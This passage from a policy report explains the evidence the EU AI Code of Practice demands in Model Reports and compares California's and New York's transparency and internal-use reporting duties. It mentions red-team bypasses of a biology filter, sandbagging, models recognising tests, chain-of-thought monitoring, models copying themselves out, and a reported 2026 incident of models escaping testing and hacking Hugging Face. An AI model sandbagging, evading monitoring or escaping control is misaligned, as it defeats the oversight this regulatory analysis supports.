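2. In the main scenario, a novice tries to grow a pathogen and needs the model's help with failed steps over at least six weeks. The company assumes that the model could give this help if it had no safeguards.
3. A filter blocks dangerous biology questions, and staff review the accounts of users who keep asking them. Only laboratories whose identity the company has checked can use the model without the filter.
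4. Testers spent 2,000 hours attacking the filter and found three ways round it. The company fixed all three, and the testers could not get past the filter in a further 500 hours.
5. The company expects attackers to find new ways round the filter anyway. In trials, its staff detected and closed each new gap within three days, while the novice in the scenario needs help for six weeks.
6. The filter would be useless against someone who had stolen the model's weights, so the company also relies on security strong enough to stop the criminal groups and insiders it considers likely to try.
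7. The company concludes that a novice could get occasional answers but not sustained help, which meets the criterion in its Framework.

The fifth step includes another safety margin, in case safeguards fail. A critic would probably challenge this step first, because a novice who saved up questions and asked them all during a three-day gap might not need six weeks of access. The company would have to show that the questions arise one at a time, as each experiment fails.

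The company must also list the foreseeable conditions that would void this argument. They might include:

- a way round the filter that stays open for more than a week;
- theft or publication of the model's weights;
- a study in which novices complete the dangerous work much faster than six weeks;
- evidence that a supposedly checked laboratory has passed its access to others;
- a later version that scores 67% or more, which with the same 18-point margin would reach the company's next tier at 85%.

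With a raw score of 35%, the same margin would give 53%, and the company could still rely on the model's lack of capability. That report would be much shorter and would need little evidence about the filter. The main condition that could void it would be a larger gain in capability than the company had allowed for. A company close to a tier therefore has a strong incentive to find reasons for a smaller margin.

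The company could get a smaller margin by changing the formula. If it treated the 10 and the 8 as independent random errors, the standard method would be to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a margin of about 12.8 points and a total of 56.8%. The model would then fall below the tier without any change in the evidence. Treating the figures this way would be a mistake, because both are gains the company expects, and expected gains add up. The company would have a better case if it could show that the two gains overlap, for example because the new tools mostly correct errors that better prompting would also correct. The Code does not settle which method to use.

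### What the Code leaves to the developer

Under the Code, each developer sets its own limit for acceptable risk. The second draft would have moved towards a common limit. Developers would have followed any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable and, where possible, defined their risk tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale", but the final text has no such scale.

Measure 3.4 allows developers to estimate risk in words or numbers. They can use a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, or ranges of percentages and of damage in euros. Campos hoped for ranges, such as a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people, and thought that governments would find them extremely valuable. Verbal estimates are much harder to compare, because one company might call a 2% chance "unlikely"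 while another uses the same word for a 20% chance.

The Code does not require a particular notation either. Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams that link each claim to the reasoning and evidence supporting it. A developer may do the same in a Model Report or write ordinary prose, in which a missing link is harder to see. The length can also vary, because the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail.

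In notes to the second draft, the drafters wrote that they left so much open because they wanted to follow existing risk management standards without fixing a process that might not suit general-purpose AI. They also argued that a fixed list of safeguards could become outdated or even counterproductive, so they preferred to specify the outcome and let developers choose the means.

The second draft contained numerical targets, which the drafters called key performance indicators, but they measured effort and coverage more than safety. One proposed target was for engineers working on elicitation for the highest risk tiers to spend 75% as many hours as those on the company's largest project outside safety. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) dropped the indicators and sharpened the reporting duties instead. The drafters' principles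 also favoured avoiding unnecessary proxy measures, to make the rules harder to circumvent. A company could have met the hours target, for example, with a large team that learned very little about the model.

The Code's drafters also wanted to leave room for better methods. In both the third draft's principles and the final Code, a developer that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should get credit for advancing the field. This is a reasonable aim when researchers disagree about how to measure many of the risks. A limit tied to one test could become meaningless within months if new models all scored close to 100%.

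Campos argues that the Code's structure makes this freedom hard to abuse. Each detailed measure serves a broader commitment to keep risk acceptable, so a company gains little by following the letter of a measure while defeating its purpose. This works well against a company that runs the required tests carelessly, but less well against one that sets a lenient standard at the start, because the broader commitment then depends on that same standard.

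In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints in the drafting. They urged the Commission to review the text regularly, for instance every two years, and asked the AI Office to issue continuing guidance on how to comply. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that signatories were still discussing the measures on model safety and systemic risk at their taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, a year after the Code was published.

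## The evidence an EU Model Report must contain

A developer must back the justification in its Model Report with evidence that AI Office staff can examine for themselves. Measures 7.3 to 7.5 of the Code list this evidence. The table below gives the main items and the question each one helps the AI Office answer.

| What the developer must provide | Question for the reader |
|---|---|
| How it looked for risks, and what it assumed about the model's use | Did the company miss a risk or a likely use? |
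| Results of its risk modelling | How would the harm happen, and which steps would the model make easier? |
| Estimates of probability and severity, with reasons | How large does the company think the risk is? |
| The risk with safeguards, compared with the risk from the fully elicited model | How much depends on the safeguards? |
| All relevant test results, with methods, scoring, elicitation and human baselines | Is the model as weak, or as strong, as its scores suggest? |
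| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Did the test measure what the company thinks it measured? |
| Every safeguard and its limitations | How could the safeguards fail? |
| The security goal and the measures that serve it | Who could still steal the model? |
| Development plans for the next six months | How soon will this assessment be out of date? |
| Developments that change the wider risk picture | Do assumptions about other models need revising too? |

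### From scenarios to estimates

The developer bases its estimates on earlier work, which starts with gathering information from outside its own tests. Under Measure 3.1, it might review published research and records of past incidents, interview experts, or study what rival models can do. It must then use what it learns to design its tests. If incident records showed that criminal hackers usually get into one computer but fail to spread through the network, a company that tested only whether its model helps with the break-in would need to explain why it didn't also test whether the model helps hackers spread.

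Measure 3.3 requires *risk modelling*, in which the developer uses its scenarios to work out how each harm could happen. In a very simple risk model, with invented figures, a company might assume that 20 people a year will try to use its model for a certain attack, that 5% of them will get past the safeguards, that 2% of those who get the model's full help will succeed, and that nobody will succeed without the model.

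20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one in 50 years

Without the safeguards, the figure would be 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year, or one attack every two and a half years. The Code requires a comparison like this, though it need not be numerical. Here it would show the AI Office that the company's case depends heavily on the 5% figure. If 15% of attackers got through instead, the risk would triple, so a careful reader would check the evidence for the 5% first.

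### Test results and samples

To put test scores in context, the Code calls for human baselines where they apply, along with comparisons between versions of the model and between test settings. The biology company in the earlier invented example scored its model at 44% on a troubleshooting test. If trained biologists average 90% on the same test, the model is far behind them, but if they average 40%, it already works at an expert's level and the company may have set its tier too high.

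The developer must report "all results" relevant to understanding the risks, not only the favourable ones. However, the developer initially decides which results are relevant.

The random samples help the reader check the scores. They may show that the model refused to answer, that a software error cut its attempts short, or that the scoring rejected good answers. Five samples will expose only common faults. If an error spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would miss it 59% of the time (0.9^5), while 50 would miss it about 0.5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would be wise to do so for any test on which a release decision depends. The developer must also hand over runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, whether or not they are in the random sample.

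Omissions are harder to spot. The Code mostly asks for descriptions, so a reader may not be able to tell whether a company skipped a step or took it but didn't mention it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in model reports, addresses this with criteria that begin with "state whether". For each of these, the developer must say that it met a condition, say that it did not, or give details that make the answer plain.

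### Safeguards, security and future plans

The developer must describe the limitations of each safeguard against misuse or misbehaviour and explain why the safeguard is robust enough under attack, given how the company distributes the model. For example, a filter on the company's own servers gives no protection once anyone can download the model.

The *security goal* specifies the attackers that the company's defences should stop. It must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. The goal must also cover any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, so a company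 could leave them out if it maintained that it did not expect them to attack.

The developer then describes its defences and how they meet the goal. Appendix 4 lists measures such as background checks and encryption of the weights. A developer that replaces one of these must show that the substitute achieves the same objective. A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than one anybody can already download.

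The six-month plan covers the techniques the developer will use to improve the model, how later versions may differ in capability and behaviour, and any new safeguards. A reader can compare this plan with the safety margin. If the developer allowed 8 points for future gains but plans a round of training that has typically added 15, the margin is too small. The Code treats these plans as subject to change, so a developer does not breach it merely by changing them.

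Measure 7.5 requires information about developments that matter beyond the model itself. The Code's examples include a new way of improving capabilities, a much more efficient architecture, better methods for training a model across distant sites, and reasoning that people find harder to read. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of dangerous plans. If a new training method made the text less legible, it would weaken every safety argument that relied on this monitoring, including those of other companies that adopted the method. The developer must provide this information at once, like the justification for release, even if it files its full report late.

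### The standard of testing

Appendix 3 requires full evaluations to have *internal validity* (the results are accurate for the test setting), *external validity* (the results are a good guide to behaviour outside it) and *reproducibility*. A developer might show internal validity by using large samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and repeating the test with different prompts. It might show external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. Developers must also include open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of tasks, because a fixed list covers only the dangers that someone anticipated.

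Testers must elicit the model's capabilities with at least as much skill as the people who would misuse it in the developer's own scenarios. If a scenario involves a criminal group that can retrain the model to remove its refusals, the testers must do the same. They must also give the model the tools it is likely to have when deployed, and guard against *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The more the case for release depends on a particular safeguard, the harder the developer must test it.

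Under the Code, testers should also have enough computing power and engineering help, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 business days for testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Where suitable, testers should also be able to examine the model's internal workings. The Model Report must describe what the testers received, which lets the AI Office judge whether they could have found a problem.

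Several of these duties refer to the "state of the art", which changes as methods improve. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The EU belongs to the network, so the AI Office now has a common text against which to compare developers' methods. But the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a company that followed the guidance exactly could still fall short of the Code's requirements.

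### Independent external evaluators

In addition to its own testing, the developer must have qualified outsiders test the model before release. These evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models, and sound information security. They must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions.

The Code allows two exceptions. The first is for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". The second is for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying any evaluators it identified. In both cases, the developer must explain in the Model Report how it met the conditions. In the second, it must also allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which in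 practice should mean a wider safety margin.

A company could qualify for the second exception after a half-hearted search. It might offer evaluators little time or poor access, receive no acceptable replies and report that nobody suitable was available. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms of the offer as well as the result.

When external evaluators take part, the developer must explain why it chose them and include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. They can also tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had, so the AI Office need not rely on the developer's account.

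After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including any chain of thought. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure procedure and the Code's other conditions. It also may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publishing would, for example, materially increase the risk.

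These terms are much better than evaluators have been used to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most about a quarter of the time the Code suggests. Companies' own policies on external evaluation have also been noncommittal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 10% on third-party replication of its tests, because the developer wrote only that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed another opinion.

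The Code still leaves open how deeply outsiders may look into a model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Black-box access:** evaluators send the model questions and read its answers.
- **Grey-box access:** they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- **White-box access:** they can examine the model's internals fully and retrain it.

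They match the levels to the Code's three ways of being "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. On that reading, black-box access could sometimes be enough, and they suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. It would be hard to defend for a model with a large jump in capability, because the Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and questioning a model may not reveal all its capabilities.

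It is also difficult to keep outside evaluations independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers retain substantial leverage over the terms of these evaluations, and the prospect of bad publicity may lead evaluators to soften their conclusions. Evaluators who hope for another contract have a similar incentive.

The AI Office has begun to address this. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission had discussed these plans with 19 organisations in July. A public scoring system would also make it harder for a developer to claim that no qualified evaluator existed. The Commission's *Call for participants*, issued in November, announced a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators,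 outsiders who would have long-term access similar to an employee's. The call leaves open which systems they could see and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact their findings.

### Objections to outside access and reporting

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that the planned access for evaluators went "far beyond the still-evolving norms". Companies usually admitted a few chosen assessors under strict rules. The paper proposed that the Code recognise alternatives such as outside research and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.

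Charnock and colleagues accept that access creates real security risks. An evaluator could leak a way around the safeguards, work out details of a model's design, or misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. An evaluator that works for several companies might also carry knowledge from one to another. They propose controlling the access to reduce these risks. Evaluators can run many of the deeper tests through an interface without holding the weights, and companies can use confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of everything an evaluator does. Some tools that would protect secrets better are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use with large models.

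The final Code partly addresses the objections. It replaces the draft's "non-restrictive" access with "adequate" access and lets developers apply security measures, including background checks. It also lists bug bounties among the ways to monitor a model after release. These cannot replace testing before release, because the public already has the model by then and normally cannot test the version without safeguards.

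The same paper argued that reporting every six months on whether the company was following its Framework and whether the Framework was adequate would divert safety staff into producing redundant documents. The final Code normally requires that assessment once a year. The most capable models still need an updated Model Report every six months, with exceptions. To save work, developers can refer to earlier filings, reuse assessments that still apply and cover closely linked models in one report.

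The remaining burden is considerable, and some of the staff who write the reports would otherwise be testing models. But a company that has done the tests properly already has most of the evidence, and much of the extra work is explaining it to outsiders.

### The route for "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 sets the rules for the shorter justification a developer may give when its model is no more dangerous than an existing one. The developer compares the two models' scenarios, benchmark scores and known features separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for the shorter justification on cyber offence but not on manipulation. The benchmarks may be lightweight but must be state of the art, and the developer must leave a margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it does not know about the existing model.

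The reference model may come from another company, but only if the developer knows enough about it. The Code presumes that the developer does if it has everything it would need to assess the model in full, including the weights. A reference model released after the Code was published must have gone through the full assessment cycle, and the AI Office must have its Model Report.

A developer that qualifies does not need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release, so the Model Report omits their reports. Instead, the developer must justify in detail how both models meet the criteria. It does not have to publish a summary of the report, and if the model qualifies for every identified risk, the six-monthly update is not required either. Because developers may reuse assessments that still apply, much of the testing section could probably shrink to benchmark comparisons and references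 to the older model's report.

This is sensible for a smaller or slightly revised model. It should be of little use for a company's most capable new model, which will usually score above every earlier one. But developers could stretch the wording, most easily through a series of small gains. The Code lets them disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, and it does not bar a model that qualified in this way from serving as the next reference. If the first model in a series scores 50% on a biology benchmark, and each successor gains 2 points and is compared only with the model before it, the fifth successor scores 60%, although each comparison showed only a minor gain. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a comparison with the last model that outsiders tested.

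A developer could also choose a benchmark that is too easy to distinguish the models. If both score 98%, they look equal even when one is far more capable on harder problems. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out such a test, if somebody checks. The condition about "known" differences has a similar weakness, since a developer that investigates less will know of fewer differences. However, the Code also counts any other reasonable grounds for thinking the risk has increased.

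A reference model can also lose its status, for example when new evidence casts doubt on its safety. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. During that time it must still act on unacceptable risk, but it would be judging the risk with less evidence than the Code normally requires.

### How much weight evaluations can bear

A developer that follows Appendix 3 closely will still have trouble proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Yoshua Bengio also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code.

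A model that completes a dangerous task in a fair test has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have recognised the test and held back. Repeating the test does not help much if the model recognises it every time. A developer that relies on low scores therefore needs separate evidence that the model was trying, for instance from its chain of thought or from retraining it to perform the task.

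Poor testing can hide abilities too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect results, which makes it hard to compare companies' figures. Marta Ziosi, the lead author, was a vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups.

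Even an accurate score measures only what a model can do, while the Code calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to derive such estimates from scores. Few evaluations involve representative numbers of human participants, so in the invented calculation above, the 2% success rate for people with the model's help might be little more than an expert's guess. Readers should treat such an estimate as the company's belief and examine the reasons for it.

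Instead of proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer can assume that the model is dangerous and rely on safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so in 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This approach is more cautious, but the developer must then show that the safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence for this as "severely limited", because many safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. A filter may be only a few months old, without the decades of service that an engineer can cite for a pressure valve, and may face attackers who keep changing their methods.

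Developers also make judgements before they have any results to report. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that companies don't have to disclose that they chose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. A company that stopped after two weeks without finding a problem could file similar results to one that stopped because the launch was near. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which developers would have to disclose but could make as they saw fit.

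The Code already requires developers to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, although the Model Report need not set them all out. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. If a release depends on a low score, the AI Office could usefully ask when the developer decided to stop testing, and why.

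## What California and New York require for each model

The transparency report that developers publish in California and New York contains much less about a single model than the EU's Model Report does. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own use of models, including models they never release.

### The contents of the transparency report

Section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code, as enacted by the California Legislature, requires every frontier developer to give seven facts:

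1. the address of its website;
2. a way for people to contact it;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages the model supports;
5. the types of output the model produces, such as text or images;
6. the model's intended uses;
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less could fit all this on half a page without mentioning danger.

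A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its frontier AI framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
4. the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for this model.

The value of these summaries depends heavily on the framework. The statute prescribes no tests, so a company whose framework requires one test per risk has only one test per risk to summarise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection understood the bill to require developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could admit that it had not assessed some risk and still file a valid report. But if the developer had promised that assessment in its framework, it would have broken its separate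 duty to comply with the framework.

Similarly, a developer that used no outside evaluators can say so under the third item. If it used them, the word "extent" suggests that the developer should give some idea of what they worked on, but it does not have to publish their names, the access they received or their findings. The EU's Model Report, by contrast, normally includes the evaluators' own reports.

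### A minimal report for an invented model

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company with $2 billion in annual revenue, releases a model called Heron 3 in March 2027, when both states' laws will apply. Larkfield's framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks and one each for weapons and loss of control. The report below would probably satisfy the text of both laws.

| Required item | Larkfield's entry |
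|---|---|
| Website | The address of Larkfield's home page |
| Contact | An email address for questions from the public |
| Release date | 2 March 2027 |
| Languages | English, French and Spanish |
| Types of output | Text, computer code and images |
| Intended uses | General assistance, software development and research |
| Restrictions | Users must be adults and must follow Larkfield's usage policy |
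| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Under its framework, Larkfield tested whether Heron 3 could give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks without human oversight, or evade human control. |
| Results | Heron 3 reached the first of Larkfield's two thresholds for cyberattacks. It did not reach the thresholds for weapons or loss of control. |
| Third-party evaluators | One outside company took part in the cyberattack tests. |
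| Other steps under the framework | Larkfield applied the safeguards its framework requires at the first cyberattack threshold. Its safety committee reviewed them and approved the release. |

A smaller frontier developer could stop after the seventh row. Larkfield's four summaries add about 80 words, and they are useful because the public learns from them that Heron 3 is good at hacking by the company's own standard. Readers can look up that standard and its safeguards in the framework.

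But the report omits the names of the tests and all scores. If Larkfield's weapons threshold were 60% on some test, the entry under "Results" would be true whether the model scored 10% or 59%. The report also omits whether the outside company agreed with Larkfield's conclusions.

The statute sets no length or level of detail for the summaries. However, one could reasonably read the "results" of a test to mean its scores, in which case a summary without figures would omit what the law requires.

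A firmer limit is that no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. Suppose Heron 3 scored well below the weapons threshold on two tests and above it on a third, which Larkfield dismissed as faulty. Writing only that the model "did not reach" the threshold would then be risky. Larkfield could defend the statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but mentioning the third test would be safer.

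This rule may also encourage companies to write less. In the online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer of the statute, one commenter argued that the threat of liability gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Someone replied that the law also obliges them to publish summaries, so they cannot avoid the subject. The commenter accepted this for the required documents, but not for interviews and blog posts. But the reply shows only that a large developer must write something under each of the four headings in those documents, and each sentence beyond that is another statement that somebody could later call misleading.

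Under California law, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures. A company that published only Larkfield's 80 words would ignore that encouragement without breaking the law.

### Why a system card is enough

Before the law existed, leading companies already published a technical report, called a *system card* or *model card*, with most major models. It describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. California lets developers comply by including the required information in a larger document of this kind. Cooley notes that the industry often calls the transparency reports themselves model cards.

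The legislature's findings help explain this choice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) says that major developers had already made frontier AI frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The legislature wanted to make reporting compulsory, and it had little reason to require a company that already published a long system card to repeat the same facts on a separate form. Such a company mainly has to check that the card covers every item, including simple ones that a technical author might forget, such as supported languages.

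The law does not require a common format, so someone who wants to compare how five companies used outside evaluators may have to search five long documents, each organised differently. A company can also shorten its next card by leaving out detailed test scores that it had been publishing voluntarily, unless its framework promises them or the omission makes the card misleading.

### What triggers a new report

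A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Selling access to a few customers counts, as does publishing the weights. Giving someone access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count, so a company can send a model to an outside testing laboratory a month before launch without publishing the report.

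Early-access programmes are harder to classify. If a company gives 40 business customers a preview and asks them to report faults, the customers are evaluating the model but also using it for their own work. Under the statute, the classification depends on the "primary purpose" of the access, which the developer is the first to judge.

The duty also covers only models above the 10^26 threshold. A large developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations needs no transparency report for it in California, however capable the model is. That amount of training is three times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

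The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer could base this decision on extra training compute, gains in dangerous capabilities, or its own judgement. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they do not have to publish a framework, so they can decide without stating a test.

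The details of the test can make a large difference. Suppose a framework requires a new report when a version has used at least 50% more training compute than the version before it. The company then releases ten updates, each with 8% more compute than the last. No update comes near the limit, yet the total has more than doubled:

1.08^10 ≈ 2.16

If the framework instead compared each version with the last one that had a report, the sixth update would trigger a new report, because 1.08^6 is about 1.59.

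A model can also become more capable without further training. A company might give it a web browser and let it run code it writes, which could greatly increase what it can do in a cyberattack. The statute does not make clear whether this creates a modified version of the model or only a new product built around the same model. A careful developer would settle this in its framework by including new tools in its test for a modified version.

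### Models that the company uses itself

A company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it keeps internal. But it may rely on such a model for its own programming and research, perhaps with access to valuable systems and fewer safeguards than a public version would have. If the model evaded control, it could do harm outside the company before the public knew it existed.

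This danger became real in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

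Internal use also matters because AI may speed up AI research. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, argues that California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates this research and so causes very rapid gains in capability. A company would probably use its newest models for such work, before or instead of releasing them.

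California's main document for these risks is a confidential summary that each large frontier developer must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). It summarises "any assessment" the developer makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. Summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing. Developers file through an online portal. Cal OES's web page for the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, repeats the statutory wording without adding a template or a minimum length.

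For Larkfield, a complete filing might read:

> Between 1 October and 31 December, Larkfield assessed the catastrophic risk from its use of one unreleased model for software development and AI research. It judged the risk low.

Cal OES would learn that an unreleased model exists and what Larkfield uses it for, but not how capable the model is, how many copies are running, which systems they can access or how Larkfield reached its judgement. The office could object that two sentences are not a real summary, but the statute sets no standard it could cite.

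The statute also does not define "assessment". A formal study that the safety team presents to the board clearly counts. It is less clear whether the term covers an engineer's memo about a model that tried to get round a restriction. The word "any" favours a broad reading, but a company could argue that the memo describes a single event and does not assess catastrophic risk.

This provision requires a company to summarise any assessments it has made, but does not require it to make them. The pressure to do so comes from the company's commitments on internal use in its framework. If a framework called for one assessment a year, the company might have nothing to summarise in three of its four quarterly filings. The law does not specify whether the company must still send a statement that it made no assessments.

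The law does not define "internal use" either, which matters for incidents like the Hugging Face hack. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate activities, but the summaries cover only internal use. A company could therefore argue that a model under test is still in development and falls outside the duty. The better reading is probably that running a model to do a task counts as use, whatever the purpose, but the text is unclear.

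The timing is also loose. If a company begins using a powerful new model the day after it files a summary, Cal OES might not hear about the model for three months, or for a year if the company has chosen a yearly schedule and can defend it as reasonable. But the company must publish the transparency report no later than the model's release.

California may add to these duties. On 18 November 2026, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

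### New York's version

From 1 January 2027, New York will require almost the same transparency report as California. The amended act published by the New York State Senate lists the same seven facts for every frontier developer and the same four summaries for large ones. The triggers and the definition of "deploy" are also the same, and a system card again counts as compliance. New York leaves out California's non-binding encouragement to go beyond the minimum, so a report written for California should also meet New York's requirements.

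The rules for summaries of internal use differ more. Both states require a summary every three months by default. In California, a developer that prefers to file once a year can inform Cal OES of its schedule, and the state would have to argue that the schedule is unreasonable. In New York, the developer must request a different schedule and keep filing every three months until the supervising office in the Department of Financial Services agrees. Cooley overlooks this difference when it describes New York's duty as matching California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that companies consider negotiating a less frequent schedule.

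New York's act also expressly allows the office to share the summaries with other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. California's corresponding provision mentions only incident reports and reports from employees.

New York's act covers fewer internal models than California's law because it applies only to models with a link to the state. If Larkfield built an unreleased model in California and ran it only there, it would have to give a summary to California but not to New York. New York's act would apply once Larkfield offered the model to customers in that state.

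New York requires one filing that California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current *disclosure statement*, which identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts for government inquiries. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement changes materially. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration had opened by mid-November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The act does not require the statement to include information about a model's risks, although the office may ask for more.

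The office could also use its rulemaking power to require test scores in transparency reports, for example, or to set a template for the summaries of internal use. Companies would then have to disclose details in New York that California's statute does not require.

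## Whether the laws demand an argument or a description

The EU's Code requires developers to argue that a model's risks are acceptable, while California and New York require them to describe how they handle severe risks and summarise what they found. The table below compares the three regimes with the parts of a safety case, with the two states in one column because their laws match on these points.

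| Part of a safety case | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Yes: each systemic risk from the model, and the overall risk, is acceptable | No |
| Reasoning from evidence to claim | Yes, in any form the developer likes | No, only summaries of assessments and results |
| Stated assumptions | Partly: how people will use the model, and what lies behind the forecasts | Only the model's intended uses |
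| Defeaters | Yes: foreseeable conditions that would void the justification | No |
| Confidence | Partly: a safety margin, but no overall statement of how sure the developer is | No |
| Independent challenge | Partly: outsiders normally test the model, but need not review the argument | No, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Decision that depends on the result | Yes: the developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable | Only if the developer's own framework says so |

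A developer can comply with both American laws without claiming that its model is safe enough. It could write, for example, "The model reached our first threshold, and we applied the safeguards for it." Readers may infer that the company considers those safeguards sufficient, but the company has not made that claim or given reasons for readers to examine.

The Code's safety margin covers only part of what engineers mean by confidence. A developer might allow 18 points for error in a test score and still doubt whether the test measures the right skill. According to Feakins and colleagues, a safety case usually includes a confidence assessment, in which engineers judge how far to trust the argument itself. The Code requires the margin but not this broader assessment.

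Independent challenge is incomplete everywhere. Under the Code, outside evaluators can show that a piece of evidence is wrong, but they need not consider whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion. Illinois will require audits, but the auditors need not judge whether a model is safe. Some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because the idea began as a replacement for safety cases, and authorities including the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it.

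The American laws can make a release depend on an argument if the company commits to making one. A company might promise in its framework to release models above a certain threshold only with a safety case, and the state could hold it to that promise. But the company would only have to summarise the steps it took, not publish the safety case. It could also drop the promise, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

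### "Justify", "describe" and "summaries"

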